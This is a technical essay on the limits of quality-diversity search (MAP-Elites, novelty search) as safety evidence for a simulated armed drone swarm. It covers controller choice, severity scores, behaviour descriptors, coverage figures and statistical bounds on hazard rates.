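A safety claim about the fielded controller c* concerns

Φ(c*, e₁), Φ(c*, e₂), Φ(c*, e₃), …

for all the conditions that the swarm will meet. The two collections have at most one member in common, Φ(c*, e₀), and even that only if the search tried c*.

Because these searches try controllers other than the fielded one, both their discoveries and their clean results are weaker evidence about the fielded swarm. Suppose a search on an armed swarm finds a controller that sends four drones across the boundary. This shows that drones with this hardware can be programmed, perhaps by accident, to leave their area, but not that the fielded drones do so. The developers could fairly reply that they never meant to use that controller. The tester has to reproduce the crossing with the fielded controller before it counts against the assurance case.

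A search over conditions avoids this problem as long as it uses exactly the same controller as the robots in the field. This premise is the easiest to check of the five behind the absence claim, because engineers can compare the software and its settings directly and repeat the comparison after every change.

Jung and colleagues found that a small repair to a swarm algorithm can cause a new problem. In one algorithm, a drone far from the swarm was pulled toward the others so strongly that it flew into a wall on the way back. Limiting the pull stopped the crashes but often left the whole swarm stuck, which required another repair. When they applied all their repairs to this algorithm at once, two of the repairs conflicted, and two known flaws remained until they retuned the settings. They found this by rerunning the 24-hour search on the repaired software. A tester who only replayed the old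 failures one at a time could have missed the conflict.

### When the controller will change

A search over controllers is still useful when nobody knows exactly which controller the swarm will run, as is always the case at the design stage, before engineers have chosen one. A map might show that some otherwise attractive controllers become dangerous after a slight change in their settings, which is a reason to choose another.

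If engineers expect software updates to change three settings during the swarm's service life, they can run a search that varies those settings within the expected range and looks for any combination that sends drones out of the area. This can reveal a dangerous update before anyone writes it. Each actual update would still need its own tests, because the search will have tried it under few conditions, if at all.

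If an operator can retune a swarm in the field, testing one controller is not enough. Engebraaten and colleagues calculate that one megabyte of memory could hold more than 8,000 controllers for their operator to switch among. For a swarm that carries such a library, the map lists the controllers the operator can select, and each one needs the tests that a single fixed controller would get.

Switches between controllers need tests too. Engebraaten and colleagues picked 16 controllers, which allow 16 × 15 = 240 switches, and present results for four, each averaged over 1,000 simulations. In one, radio coverage jumped briefly, probably because the drones bunched together on the way to their new positions. The jump doesn't appear in either controller's place in the map. A library of 8,000 controllers would allow about 64 million switches, so a cautious developer would give the operator a short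 list.

Drones that keep adjusting their controllers on board after deployment are even harder to test, because a tester can't know which controller they will be using a month later. She has to consider every controller the learning could reach, each under many conditions. Testing 1,000 controllers under 1,000 conditions takes a million runs. Engebraaten and colleagues needed about 16 hours on 132 processor threads for roughly 200,000 runs, and at that rate a million would take about 80 hours.

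Testing 1,000 controllers is computationally feasible, but it is a tiny sample. The controller has 29 settings that affect the swarm, so even two values for each would give 2²⁹, or about 537 million, combinations. The developers of an armed swarm could make the search much smaller by restricting what the drones may learn, or by switching learning off before deployment.

### Keeping the worst run in each cell

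Suppose the tester of the armed swarm rightly freezes the controller, varies the conditions and stores one scenario in each cell of the map. If she keeps mission success as the fitness function, the map can still lose the run she is looking for. The table shows four runs from the same cell, in which two to four drones have failed and the opponent has put out three decoys. The drones search for ten targets, and the third column gives the position of the drone that came closest to leaving the area, or went farthest outside it.

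| Run | Targets found | Position relative to the boundary | If fitness is mission success | If fitness is severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 120 m inside | Stored | Stored |
| 2 | 8 | 15 m inside | Discarded | Replaces run 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 m outside | Discarded | Replaces run 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 60 m inside | Replaces run 1 | Discarded |

With mission success as the fitness, the cell keeps run 4, in which the drones found every target and stayed well inside their area, so it doesn't record the boundary crossing in run 3. The same algorithm can instead use the severity of the harm as the fitness, measured here as the farthest any drone got outside the boundary in meters, with negative values for runs that stayed inside. The four runs then score −120, −15, 40 and −60, and the cell keeps run 3.

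The score also steers the search, because MAP-Elites makes new scenarios by altering stored ones. If the score is mission success, the search alters run 4 and moves toward conditions that suit the swarm. If the score is severity, it alters run 2, which was a near miss, and then run 3. Scoring by mission success can still reveal a danger, since drones that cut across the boundary might find more targets and so be stored in the cell. But the tester then sees the crossing only if it helped the mission.

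A severity score works best if it changes before anything goes wrong. If the tester counted only friendly drones struck, nearly every run would score 0, and the tester could not tell which runs came closer to failure to guide the search. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RSFuzz*, used a graded score to search for failures in three swarm algorithms. One part of it is the distance between a drone and the nearest obstacle minus the smallest safe distance, which shrinks as the drone approaches the obstacle. Other parts cover speed, acceleration, spacing and progress toward the goal. Their search was 17.75% more effective on average than the best earlier tool, and they reproduced some of the flaws on small real drones.

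Zhou and colleagues average their score over the whole swarm. For the armed drones, an average could hide a single drone that crosses the boundary. If 19 drones are 100 meters inside the boundary and the twentieth is 5 meters outside it, the average position is (19 × 100 − 5)/20, or about 95 meters inside. The tester should instead score the run by its worst drone at its worst moment, which gives 5 meters outside.

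She also has four hazards to consider, and meters beyond a boundary don't convert naturally into seconds of flight after a recall or into strikes on friendly drones. Combining them into a single score would need weights that somebody has to defend. She can avoid this by keeping a separate map for each hazard. Each simulated run can be a candidate for all four maps, so the extra maps require little additional computing.

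When a score is poorly designed, a search easily finds behaviors that raise it without achieving what was intended. In earlier work, Engebraaten and colleagues measured exploration by the average number of visits to each part of the area, and the search produced drones that went back and forth between two spots. A severity score can fail in a similar way. If the scenarios may include any wind speed, the search will soon fill the boundary map with cases where drones leave the area in hurricane-force winds, although nobody would launch them in those conditions. The tester has to limit the scenarios to conditions in which the swarm might operate.

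A severity map will favor scenarios in which things went wrong by chance, for the same reason that the maps of Engebraaten and colleagues filled up with lucky controllers. But a rare crossing still matters to the tester, so she should keep it and find out how rare it is. If she replays the scenario of run 3 with 200 different sets of random numbers and drones leave the area in six of them, she has a hazard she can reproduce and a rate of about 3% for that scenario. The rate in service would also depend on how often the swarm meets such a scenario.

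## Dangers that the chosen measurements do not register

Severity scores, and the descriptors that sort runs into cells, help only if they change when something dangerous happens. The absence claim's descriptor premise is that the descriptors do so, and it fails if the tester records the wrong numbers. Average speed and scatter may suit a swarm of camera drones, but they are a poor choice for the twenty armed drones.

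### Two runs with the same numbers

Suppose the armed drones search a circular area with a radius of 1,000 meters, and R in the scatter formula is also 1,000 meters. In an orderly run, the drones are evenly spaced on a ring 600 meters from the center, and each flies at 60% of its top speed. Average speed, scaled from 0 to 1, is 0.6, and scatter is 600²/1,000² = 0.36. In a second run, one drone strays to 1,100 meters from the center, 100 meters outside the boundary, while the other nineteen stay on the ring. Average speed is still 0.6, and scatter rises to about 0.40. On a grid with four intervals per descriptor, both runs fall into the same cell.

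A grid with 100 intervals per descriptor would separate these two runs, but the crossing would then share a cell with a different harmless run, in which twenty drones fly on a ring with a radius of about 634 meters, all well inside the area. That run has exactly the same average speed and scatter as the one with the stray drone, so no grid can separate them, however fine. Simulating ten million more runs wouldn't help either, because the program would sort them by the same two numbers.

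Scatter measures distances from the swarm's own center, and neither descriptor's formula includes the boundary. If the whole swarm flew its search five kilometers from where it should be, both descriptors would be the same as for a search in the right place. Averaging over time also makes a brief exit harder to detect. If the drone is outside the boundary for 30 seconds, averaging over a ten-minute run reduces the rise in scatter from 0.04 to 0.002.

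A danger that shares a cell with other behaviors can still appear on the map if fitness measures severity, but each cell keeps only one run. If a drone with a broken radio gets 40 meters outside the boundary in one run, and a drone chasing a decoy gets 30 meters outside in another run in the same cell, the map keeps only the first, and the tester learns of one fault instead of two. If neither the descriptors nor the fitness measures boundary crossings, the map may keep a harmless run instead. Unlike an empty cell, that filled cell doesn't show the tester that anything is missing.

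### Unmeasured, merged and unrecognized dangers

A danger is unmeasured if nothing in the record of a run distinguishes it from normal operation. Drones that keep searching after a recall may trace the same paths as drones that have not been recalled. If the simulator logs positions and speeds but not radio messages, no descriptor computed from the log can distinguish the two. Mattson and Brown's method works from pictures of the robots' paths, and they note that behaviors defined partly by wireless communication would need other data as well.

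A danger is merged if the recorded data distinguish it from safe behavior but the descriptors leave that information out. The boundary crossing is an example, since the simulator had every drone's position.

A danger is unrecognized if the map includes the dangerous run but nobody sees that it is dangerous, even when a reviewer watches it. For example, a replay of fifteen drones circling an object looks like a success unless the replay marks the object as a decoy.

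An unmeasured danger needs a fuller log, a merged one needs other descriptors or another score, and an unrecognized one needs better review. Searching longer with the same measurements would not solve any of these problems.

### How descriptors change what a search finds

Gomes and colleagues ran the same novelty search with different descriptors and compared the behaviors it found. In one task, seven simulated robots had to gather into a single cluster in a walled arena three meters square. The search tested each controller in ten simulations of 250 seconds, and the team repeated every search 30 times. One descriptor recorded the robots' average distance from their common center every five seconds, giving 50 numbers per run. Another recorded the number of separate clusters at the same moments.

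The two versions did about equally well at the task but solved it differently. When the search used distance from the center as its descriptor, it often found behaviors in which the robots drove to the walls first and used them to meet. When it used the number of clusters, it found behaviors in which the robots followed one another until they formed a single moving file. Gomes and colleagues attribute the difference to conflation, meaning that each descriptor doesn't distinguish between certain behaviors. Distance from the center doesn't show whether the robots stand in one clump or several, and the number of clusters doesn't show how far apart the clumps are.

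In the other task, five robots shared a charging station that held one robot at a time. Each started with 1,000 units of energy and used 5 units a second standing still or 10 at full speed, so even a motionless robot ran out after 200 of the 250 seconds unless it recharged. The shorter descriptor consisted of the share of robots that survived and the average energy of those still running. The longer one added the robots' average speed and average distance from the station. In one efficient solution, robots charged, moved a short way off and waited almost motionless. This solution appeared less often with the shorter descriptor, which does not include speed.

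The search with the longer descriptor did significantly worse at keeping robots running. Changing how fast the robots move is easier than keeping them alive, so the search mainly explored differences in speed. In almost every region it explored, at most one robot survived. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* warns of the opposite problem, that "excessive conflation" of different behaviors can keep a search from finding certain kinds of solution.

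A safety tester wants to find failures, so she can accept a search that concentrates on failed robots. Her concern is that the search will use its runs on easy variations in flying speed and neglect rare combinations of broken radios and decoys.

The descriptors from the armed-swarm example, five hand-made measures from Brown and colleagues that include average speed and scatter, did badly in a direct test. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues applied them to 500 labeled videos of simulated swarms. They compared videos in threes, two of the same behavior and one of another, and checked whether the matching pair had the more similar descriptors. When the pair showed dispersal and the third video showed random motion, the descriptors failed this check 27% of the time.

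Three novelty searches with the chosen descriptors, each returning ten typical runs, never returned dispersal, in which robots spread out in all directions. Searches with a descriptor learned from unlabeled videos returned it twice each on average, and dispersal also worked on real robots. Missing this behavior would be bad for an armed swarm, because dispersing drones may leave their area.

### Descriptors learned from human judgment

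If hand-made descriptors group together behaviors that should be kept separate, a neural network could learn better ones. Mattson and Brown's network takes a 50-by-50-pixel grayscale image of the robots' paths over the last 160 of 1,200 time steps and reduces it to five numbers, as many as Brown and colleagues used.

They trained it on triplets of pictures: an anchor a, a positive p that should count as the same behavior, and a negative n that should not. The penalty for each triplet is

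λ = max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + m, 0)

where the distances are between the pictures' descriptors and m is a margin fixed in advance. If m is 1, p lies 0.4 from a, and n lies 0.9 from a, the penalty is 0.4 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.5. Training changes the network to reduce the penalty, which reaches zero once n is at least 1 farther from a than p is.

In the first stage of training, p was a cropped and rotated copy of a, and n came from another randomly chosen controller. In the second stage, a person sorted a small share of the pictures into classes of behavior, adding new classes where necessary, and the program built triplets from those classes. Mattson and Brown tested the descriptors on triplets from 200 labeled runs left out of training. The table shows how often the matching pair lay closer together than the mismatched pair, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

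| Descriptors | Robots with one sensor | Robots with two sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 69.13% | 61.37% |
| Hand-made | 84.65% | 67.52% |
| Learned without human labels | 86.51% | 72.11% |
| Learned with labels and a filter | 88.09% | 74.33% |

Learning the descriptors helped, especially for the two-sensor robots, which the hand-made descriptors were not designed for. But the best network still got about one triplet in eight wrong for the one-sensor robots and one in four for the two-sensor robots. When Mattson and Brown used it in novelty search, the average number of distinct behaviors, counting "random" as one, rose from 5.8 to 6.0 with one sensor and from 5.1 to 6.1 with two. One rare behavior of the two-sensor robots, circling along a dented path, never appeared with the learned descriptors but sometimes did with the hand-made ones.

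*Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), a paper on searching for new sounds, notes that hand-made descriptors may miss important relationships and that descriptors learned from labels can inherit the biases of their training data. Mattson and Brown's training shows how a safety tester could run into the same problem. The cropped copies kept between 60% and 100% of a picture's width and height, so a robot near the edge could be in the anchor and missing from the copy. The training rewarded the network for treating the two as the same behavior. In a picture of the armed swarm, the drone at the edge may be the one leaving its area. If a drone crossed the boundary and came back before the last 160 steps, the picture would not show the crossing.

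The filter is another source of bias because it removes controllers that seem unlikely to produce interesting behavior, including "neglectful" ones, in which a robot hardly changes its motion when it senses another. In a sample of 1,000 controllers, it removed 230 of the 777 that Mattson and Brown considered random, along with 12 that produced emergent behavior. The simulated robots slide past each other without harm, but armed drones that ignored their neighbors could collide.

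Learned descriptors may also work less well on swarms unlike those in the training data. Mattson, Clark and Brown reused the network, which was trained only on uniform swarms, on their mixed swarms. About 48% of the typical runs that novelty search returned were "random", compared with 34% when the same network sorted randomly sampled runs. The search had selected for differences in the five numbers that meant nothing to the people watching.

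### Descriptors learned without labels

A program can also learn descriptors without human judgment. AURORA, the method in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021), alternates between searching for behaviors and training an encoder, a program that compresses a robot's raw sensor data into a few numbers. One common type is trained to reduce the average squared error in rebuilding the original data from those numbers.

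Training an encoder to minimize average squared error favors common behavior over rare behavior. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a drone 500 meters from its normal position. An encoder that ignores the stray drone adds 500²/1,000 = 250 square meters to the average error per run. A five-meter error for each of the twenty drones in every run adds 20 × 5² = 500 square meters, so removing these small errors improves the training score twice as much as registering the stray drone.

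Retraining the encoder can also remove runs from the map. Cazenille (2021), in *Ensemble Feature Extraction for Multi-Container Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, explains that AURORA has to recompute the descriptors of every stored run after it updates the encoder. Some runs that were far apart then end up close together, and the program keeps only the best of them. A dangerous run that a tester had seen in the map might therefore be gone after an update.

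Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start from a much fuller description of a controller, its occupancy measure:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a), summed over all time steps t

The occupancy measure is how often the robot is in state s and takes action a, with earlier moments weighted more heavily by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Under standard assumptions, no two controllers have the same occupancy measure, so none are merged at this stage. But a grid needs just a few numbers, and controllers are merged again when the program compresses the occupancy measure to get them.

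On six simulated tasks with single robots, AutoQD achieved a higher QD-score than hand-made descriptors every time, even though Hedayatian and Nikolaidis computed the score on the hand-made grid. But with a simulated two-legged walker, it put too much weight on the feet and missed ways of walking in which the robot lifts its legs fully. The compression also gives more weight to controllers with high fitness, which is a drawback if fitness means mission success but could help a tester whose fitness is severity. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the 500th time step counts for less than 1% as much as the first, so AutoQD may barely register a drone that ignores a recall, which typically happens late in the mission.

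Descriptors that need no training can lose rare events just as easily. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* proposes sorting every robot's sensor and motor readings into a limited set of states and counting the time the swarm spends in each. The solutions found this way were as good as those found with hand-made descriptors. To keep the counts manageable, the method drops any state that accounts for less than 1% of the total. Twenty drones on a ten-minute mission fly for 12,000 drone-seconds, so the method would drop a state that only one drone occupied, for 100 seconds.

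### Descriptors built from a list of hazards

The tester can avoid much of this by measuring the hazards directly. For the armed swarm she might record four numbers per run.

| Hazard | Number to record |
|---|---|
| Drones leave the area | Farthest distance that any drone got outside |
| Drones mass on a decoy | Most drones near any one decoy at the same moment |
| Drones strike friendly drones | Smallest distance between a weapon's aim point and a friendly drone |
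| Drones search after the recall | Longest time that any drone kept searching |

Each number describes the worst drone or the worst moment, and can serve as a descriptor or a severity score. Using these numbers is the most dependable way to address merging. It also exposes unmeasured dangers, because if a tester can't compute one of the numbers from the log, the log is incomplete.

Descriptors drawn entirely from a hazard list cover only dangers that someone thought of, so they give up much of an illumination search's chance of finding dangers that nobody imagined. Suppose the recall works so well that all twenty drones dive at once for the same landing site, where the ground crew is standing. All four measurements look excellent, because no drone left the area, massed on a decoy or aimed at a friend, and the time spent searching after the recall is close to zero. A search that favors high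 severity would even steer away from such runs.

Software may help a team find more things to measure. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), the program prompts a language model to write the descriptor function for a robot that handles objects. The prompt asks for four moments in the simulation and code to extract information at each. Four evenly spaced moments in a ten-minute flight would catch a 30-second boundary crossing about one time in five. The prompt also allows moments tied to events, such as the first contact between gripper and object. For an armed swarm, the event could be a drone's first step outside its area. A language model might well suggest events that a team had forgotten, but it could also miss some.

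Sorting runs by their conditions removes the need to define cells by behavior. Bossens and Tarapore (2020), in *QED*, observe that chosen descriptors may omit important information, such as brief interactions between robots. Their map sorts runs by six features of the robots and their surroundings, including the number of robots, the number of obstacles and the range of the sensors. Each feature takes four values, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 cells. They used the map to evolve controllers that help a ten-robot swarm recover from faults, but a tester could use the same layout with a fixed controller. Every run under the same conditions lands in the same cell, so the fitness function alone determines which behavior the map keeps. A run showing a danger that the function does not measure stays in the map only by luck.

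### Several maps and human review

A tester can keep several maps with different descriptors, so that runs grouped together in one may be separate in another. Cazenille did this with AURORA, giving each map its own encoder and adding a training term that encourages the encoders to differ. He found that several maps produced more diverse solutions than one. The experiments used a simulated two-legged walker, not a swarm.

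Cazenille compared two ways of allocating simulation runs among several maps. Dividing 100,000 runs equally among four maps would leave 25,000 for each. If the maps share every run, no extra simulation is needed, but successful runs tend to spread to all the maps and reduce their variety. Separate hazard maps should lose less variety this way, because each scores the same run differently. Adding maps does not help detect an unmeasured danger, since they all draw on the same log.

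More maps also mean more runs for people to examine. Suppose the tester keeps one map for each of the four hazards and a fifth with general descriptors. If each holds about 2,000 runs, like a typical map by Engebraaten and colleagues, watching all 10,000 at one minute each would take her 167 hours, or about four working weeks. She would have to repeat the work after any software update that changed the map.

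A reviewer of the armed swarm can save time by having software check for the listed hazards while she looks for others. Mattson, Clark and Brown's reviewers watched only 150 of 5,000 runs and still found 91.4% more behaviors than the best automatic search. But a program chose those runs by their descriptors, so a run whose descriptor resembled those of familiar runs was unlikely to be shown. Some of the runs she watches should therefore be chosen at random. She also needs a replay that shows the boundary, the decoys, the friendly forces and the moment of the recall, and instructions to consider who could get hurt.

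Keeping the full log of every run, including those left out of the map, also takes little storage. Six numbers per drone, recorded ten times a second for ten minutes, come to about 3 megabytes per run, so 100,000 runs would fit on one ordinary disk. When someone thinks of the landing-site hazard a month later, the tester can score all the old runs for it in a few hours and may find it without a new search. She would learn little from not finding it, because nothing had steered the original search toward it.

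For each listed hazard, an assessor can test whether the measurements register it before relying on them. For example, she can edit the log of an orderly run so that one drone spends one second outside the boundary, then recompute the scores. If they don't change, the measurements don't register that hazard. If positions are logged every five seconds, the interval that Gomes and colleagues used for their clustering robots, the log would miss a one-second crossing four times out of five. She can't run this test for hazards that nobody has listed, so an assurance case that cites the behavior map should limit its claim to the hazards that passed.

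## How much of the behavior a search has covered

Good measurements don't help if no run produces the hazard. A claim that a hazard is absent assumes that the search found the behaviors the swarm can produce. People tend to support that assumption with a coverage figure, which means little unless the tester knows the total it is a share of.

### Cells, behaviors and input conditions

The word "coverage" can refer to three different shares:

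- Coverage of cells is the share of a map's compartments that hold at least one run.
- Coverage of behaviors is the share of the distinct things a swarm can do that have turned up in at least one run.
- Coverage of input conditions is the share of the possible starting positions, weather, failures and opponents' moves that the tests have examined.

A search on the armed swarm could fill every cell of a map in calm weather alone, leaving most conditions untested. A tester could also run every combination of wind speed and number of decoys, see the same orderly flight pattern each time, and fill only two cells. A filled cell counts once even if several behaviors fall within it.

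The search premise depends on what share of the possible behaviors a search has found, which nobody can calculate without a full list of behaviors. Mattson, Clark and Brown could say that their best method missed about six of 23 behaviors only because they had pooled the results of all their searches, and that pool may itself be incomplete.

A search can cover most conditions and still miss most failures. Tu, Suo and colleagues, in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving car's planning software in ten simulated traffic scenarios, each with five adjustable parameters. The car failed a test if its distance to a collision fell below one meter. A common industry method divides each parameter into intervals, runs one test for a combination of intervals, and assumes the result holds throughout that combination. With 1,000 tests per scenario, this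 method gave a verdict on 87.7% of the conditions but identified only 25% of those in which the car failed. Of the conditions it marked as safe, 18.9% were unsafe.

Tu and colleagues' own method estimates the chance of passing at every point and concentrates tests where that estimate is uncertain or close to the line between passing and failing. It classified 94.3% of the conditions as passing or failing but identified only 58.9% of the failures.

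### 230 cells out of 400

Nobody knows beforehand how many cells of a map can be filled. Suppose the armed swarm's map has 400 cells and the search fills 230. If the drones can reach only those 230, the search has filled every cell it could, but if they can reach all 400, it has filled only 57.5% of them.

A map can stop growing temporarily, so a pause doesn't show that the search has found every behavior. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail, on an image-decoding library for a week. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path through the code. After 24 hours, it had found only about 150 more paths, but it had found the latest one 31 seconds earlier. A search over swarm scenarios could also find nothing new for thousands of runs and then reach a region with thirty empty cells.

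Even the number of filled cells depends on the rule for which cells a result can fill. *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026) describes a search for varied sounds using a version of MAP-Elites. When one sound could occupy every cell that was empty or held a weaker sound, the map was full from the start. When each sound could occupy only the cell it fitted best, the same kind of search filled 57.4% of the cells.

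Knowing the number of reachable cells would still not be enough. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) studies models that grade the reasoning of other AI systems. To test what coverage proves, Shihab and Afrin built an artificial map of 576 cells, gave each a known severity between 0 and 1, and ran MAP-Elites on it. They treated every cell the search reached as repaired, with a severity of 0.017.

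| Cells covered | Worst severity remaining |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% (all but one) | 0.15 |

Shihab and Afrin prove that no formula can turn the share of cells covered into a limit on the severity of the worst cell, because the worst cell may be one the search has not covered. The share does limit the average severity over all cells, which at 96% coverage cannot exceed 0.96 × 0.017 + 0.04 × 1, or about 0.056. But someone testing an armed swarm has to worry about a single cell in which drones strike friendly drones.

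### What a search finds in the long run

A search that can propose every possible scenario will find every reachable cell eventually. Suppose that each new run has at least a probability p of landing in a certain cell, whatever the map already contains. The chance that the search misses the cell in n runs is then at most

(1 − p)ⁿ

which shrinks toward zero as n grows. How fast it shrinks depends on p. The table gives the chance of missing the cell when p is the exact probability on every run.

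| Chance per run | Missed after 10,000 runs | Missed after 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.5% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.9% | 90.5% |

The tester doesn't know which cell describes the hazard she fears. Even if the search would eventually reach every cell, she can't put a limit on the chance that a particular number of runs has missed that hazard. If the program makes only small changes to stored scenarios and can't jump across a gap between them, it may never reach the cell.

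Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, calculated how long a simple version of MAP-Elites takes to fill a map whose cells are all reachable. The solutions are strings of n zeros and ones, sorted into cells by their number of ones. The program copies a stored string and flips each digit with a probability of about 1/n. If every possible number of ones has its own cell, the expected time to fill the map grows no faster than n² log n. For strings of 99 digits, this is about 45,000 runs, leaving aside a constant factor.

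Larger cells can make the search much slower. If each cell covers five different numbers of ones, there are 20 cells instead of 100, but the same kind of calculation gives about 1.5 billion runs when fitness is the number of ones. The program keeps only the string with the most ones in each cell, so it has to lose five ones in a single step to reach the next cell down. A severity map could have the same difficulty, since the worst scenario in a large cell may lie far from the border with an undiscovered cell.

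No similar calculation is available for the armed swarm, because without running the simulation, nobody can work out the chance that an altered scenario will land in a given cell.

### Why a map carries no probabilities

Suppose eight of the 230 filled cells contain a boundary crossing. That is about 3.5% of them, but the chance of a crossing on a mission could be 40% or one in a million, because the search spends many runs on conditions that almost never occur. The rate in service is

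rate = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ, summed over all cells

where wᵢ is the share of missions that belong to cell i, and pᵢ is the share of those missions in which the hazard occurs. The map supplies neither number.

Random runs can put a limit on the rate. The tester writes down how often she expects each condition in service, draws scenarios independently from that mix, and simulates each with the fielded controller. If the hazard has a rate p, the chance that n such runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

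p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.0003. If it were any higher, she would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no hazard.

A rate of 0.0003 may still be too high. An armed force that flew 100 missions a day would fly 36,500 a year, and a hazard at that rate would occur in about 11 of them. To lower the upper limit on the rate to one in a million, a tester needs about three million clean runs. These would take ten days at the speed Engebraaten and colleagues achieved, and longer in a more detailed simulator. If she finds a hazard and the developers repair the controller, she has to start counting again from zero.

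The limit applies only to the mix of conditions she wrote down, and rates can change sharply when conditions do.

Spreading the runs evenly over the map would cover the cells well but put a much weaker limit on the hazard rate across missions. Suppose the cells sort scenarios by their conditions, 60% of missions fall into one cell of ordinary conditions, and a tester divides 10,000 runs among 400 cells, with 25 in each. Twenty-five clean runs in the ordinary cell can't rule out a hazard rate of about 11% there, which would affect nearly 7% of all missions. If the 10,000 runs were instead drawn from the expected mix of missions and all were clean, the limit would be 0.03%.

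### The chance that the next run shows something new

The 3/n limit concerns hazards that the tester's software can recognize. The Good-Turing estimate concerns kinds of behavior that have not yet appeared. Böhme borrowed it from ecology, where biologists use it to judge how much of a forest's wildlife a survey has missed. He treats a program input as a captured animal and the path that input takes through the code as its species. For a swarm, the cell in which a run lands can serve as the species.

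The calculation counts the singletons, meaning the species that turned up exactly once, and divides by the number of runs. Suppose 10,000 random runs of the armed swarm include 12 that are alone in their cells. The estimated chance that the next run lands in a new cell is then

12/10,000 = 0.0012

or about one run in 830. To see why this works, imagine that any one of the 10,000 runs had come last. It would have shown something new only if no other run had landed in its cell, which is true of the 12 singletons and no others.

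In Böhme's experiment, 447 paths had occurred exactly once after 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would do something new was about 7 in a million. A day into the test, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million and the fuzzer had found no crashes. Böhme's definition of a species includes whether the program crashed, so an input that crashes it in an undiscovered way belongs to a new species. The chance of such a crash on the next input therefore can't exceed the chance of a new species. He presents this as an answer to the older view, which he attributes to Hamlet and Taylor, that testers can't claim any degree of confidence from a test that finds no faults, however long it runs.

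For a swarm, the argument holds only if a dangerous run would land in a new cell. A boundary crossing that lands in the same cell as earlier orderly flights would not count as new. Böhme also notes that the estimate applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, so it would not cover radio failure if the swarm tester never simulated it. Good-Turing also gives only an estimate, without the stated confidence of the 3/n limit.

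A single run can show several behaviors, which distorts the count. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test of a program enters an unexplored branch and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 tests gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one singleton. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. A swarm tester who records splits, crossings and collisions separately should count runs in the same way, since one bad run may contain all of these behaviors.

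### Comparing two searches

Two searches of the same swarm can provide a rough estimate of the total number of behaviors. Suppose one search finds 80 behaviors, another finds 60, and 40 appear in both lists. The second search found half of the behaviors on the first list. If it finds half of everything, its 60 behaviors are half of the total:

80 × 60/40 = 120

Together the searches found 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 different behaviors, so about 20 remain.

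This calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that all behaviors are equally easy to find. Suppose a swarm has 50 common behaviors, each of which a search finds 90% of the time, and 150 rare ones, each of which it finds 10% of the time. Each search then finds about 45 common and 15 rare behaviors, 60 in all. Two searches share about 42, nearly all of them common, so the formula gives 60 × 60/42, or about 86, when the true number is 200. Together the searches find about 78 behaviors, so the tester would believe about eight were left to find when there were about 122, nearly all of them rare.

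The estimate can also be uninformative. Wei and colleagues' evolved obstacle layouts produced 17 types of split, including all 9 that their random layouts produced. The formula gives 17 × 9/9 = 17, implying that there were no more types to find, but their list had three more that might or might not be possible.

Searches can also differ in what they favor. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (Kaiser and Hamann, 2024) compares novelty search with a method called minimize surprise, which gives each robot one neural network that controls its movement and another that predicts its next sensor readings. Evolution then favors pairs of networks that predict accurately. Both methods used the same basic evolutionary algorithm on 100 simulated robots. Kaiser and Hamann ran each method 50 times on a 15-by-15 grid and 50 times on a 20-by-20 grid, then sorted the final arrangements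 into nine patterns, such as lines, pairs, clusters and random dispersion.

Novelty search and minimize surprise produced significantly different mixes of patterns on both boards. Novelty search found more kinds of pattern when Kaiser and Hamann counted all 250,000 controllers it had tried per board, but they compared these with only 50 controllers from minimize surprise. When they kept just the 50 best-formed arrangements from novelty search, tight groups dominated on both boards, and minimize surprise showed more kinds of pattern on the smaller board but fewer on the larger one.

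On sparsely filled boards, random controllers showed more variety than the evolved ones, though fewer robots took part in each pattern. The list of behaviors a search produces therefore depends partly on what that search rewards. Kaiser and Hamann say their list of nine patterns may be incomplete because they drew it up after looking at their results.

Differences between search methods help testers find dangers, so a tester should run several. But those differences also distort estimates of how many behaviors remain. Searches that favor the same easy behaviors overlap too much, which makes the total look too small, while searches that favor opposite kinds of behavior overlap too little, which makes it look too large.

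### Why an adaptive search gives false comfort

An illumination search violates the assumptions behind the 3/n limit and the Good-Turing estimate. MAP-Elites makes new scenarios from stored ones, so its runs are not independent, and the chance of any given outcome changes as the map fills. Ten thousand runs that descend from a few early scenarios may provide no more evidence than several hundred independent ones. The runs also don't follow the expected mix of missions. A search that looks for hazards and finds none may well be better evidence than the same number of random runs, but these formulas can't quantify that evidence.

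The Good-Turing estimate tends to be too low. When MAP-Elites first produces a rare behavior, it stores the scenario and starts making altered copies of it. Many of these copies land in the same cell, so a behavior that random sampling would have shown once may appear 20 times and no longer count as a singleton. If 10 of the 12 singletons in the earlier example were lost this way, the estimate would fall from 0.0012 to 0.0002 even though the swarm had not changed.

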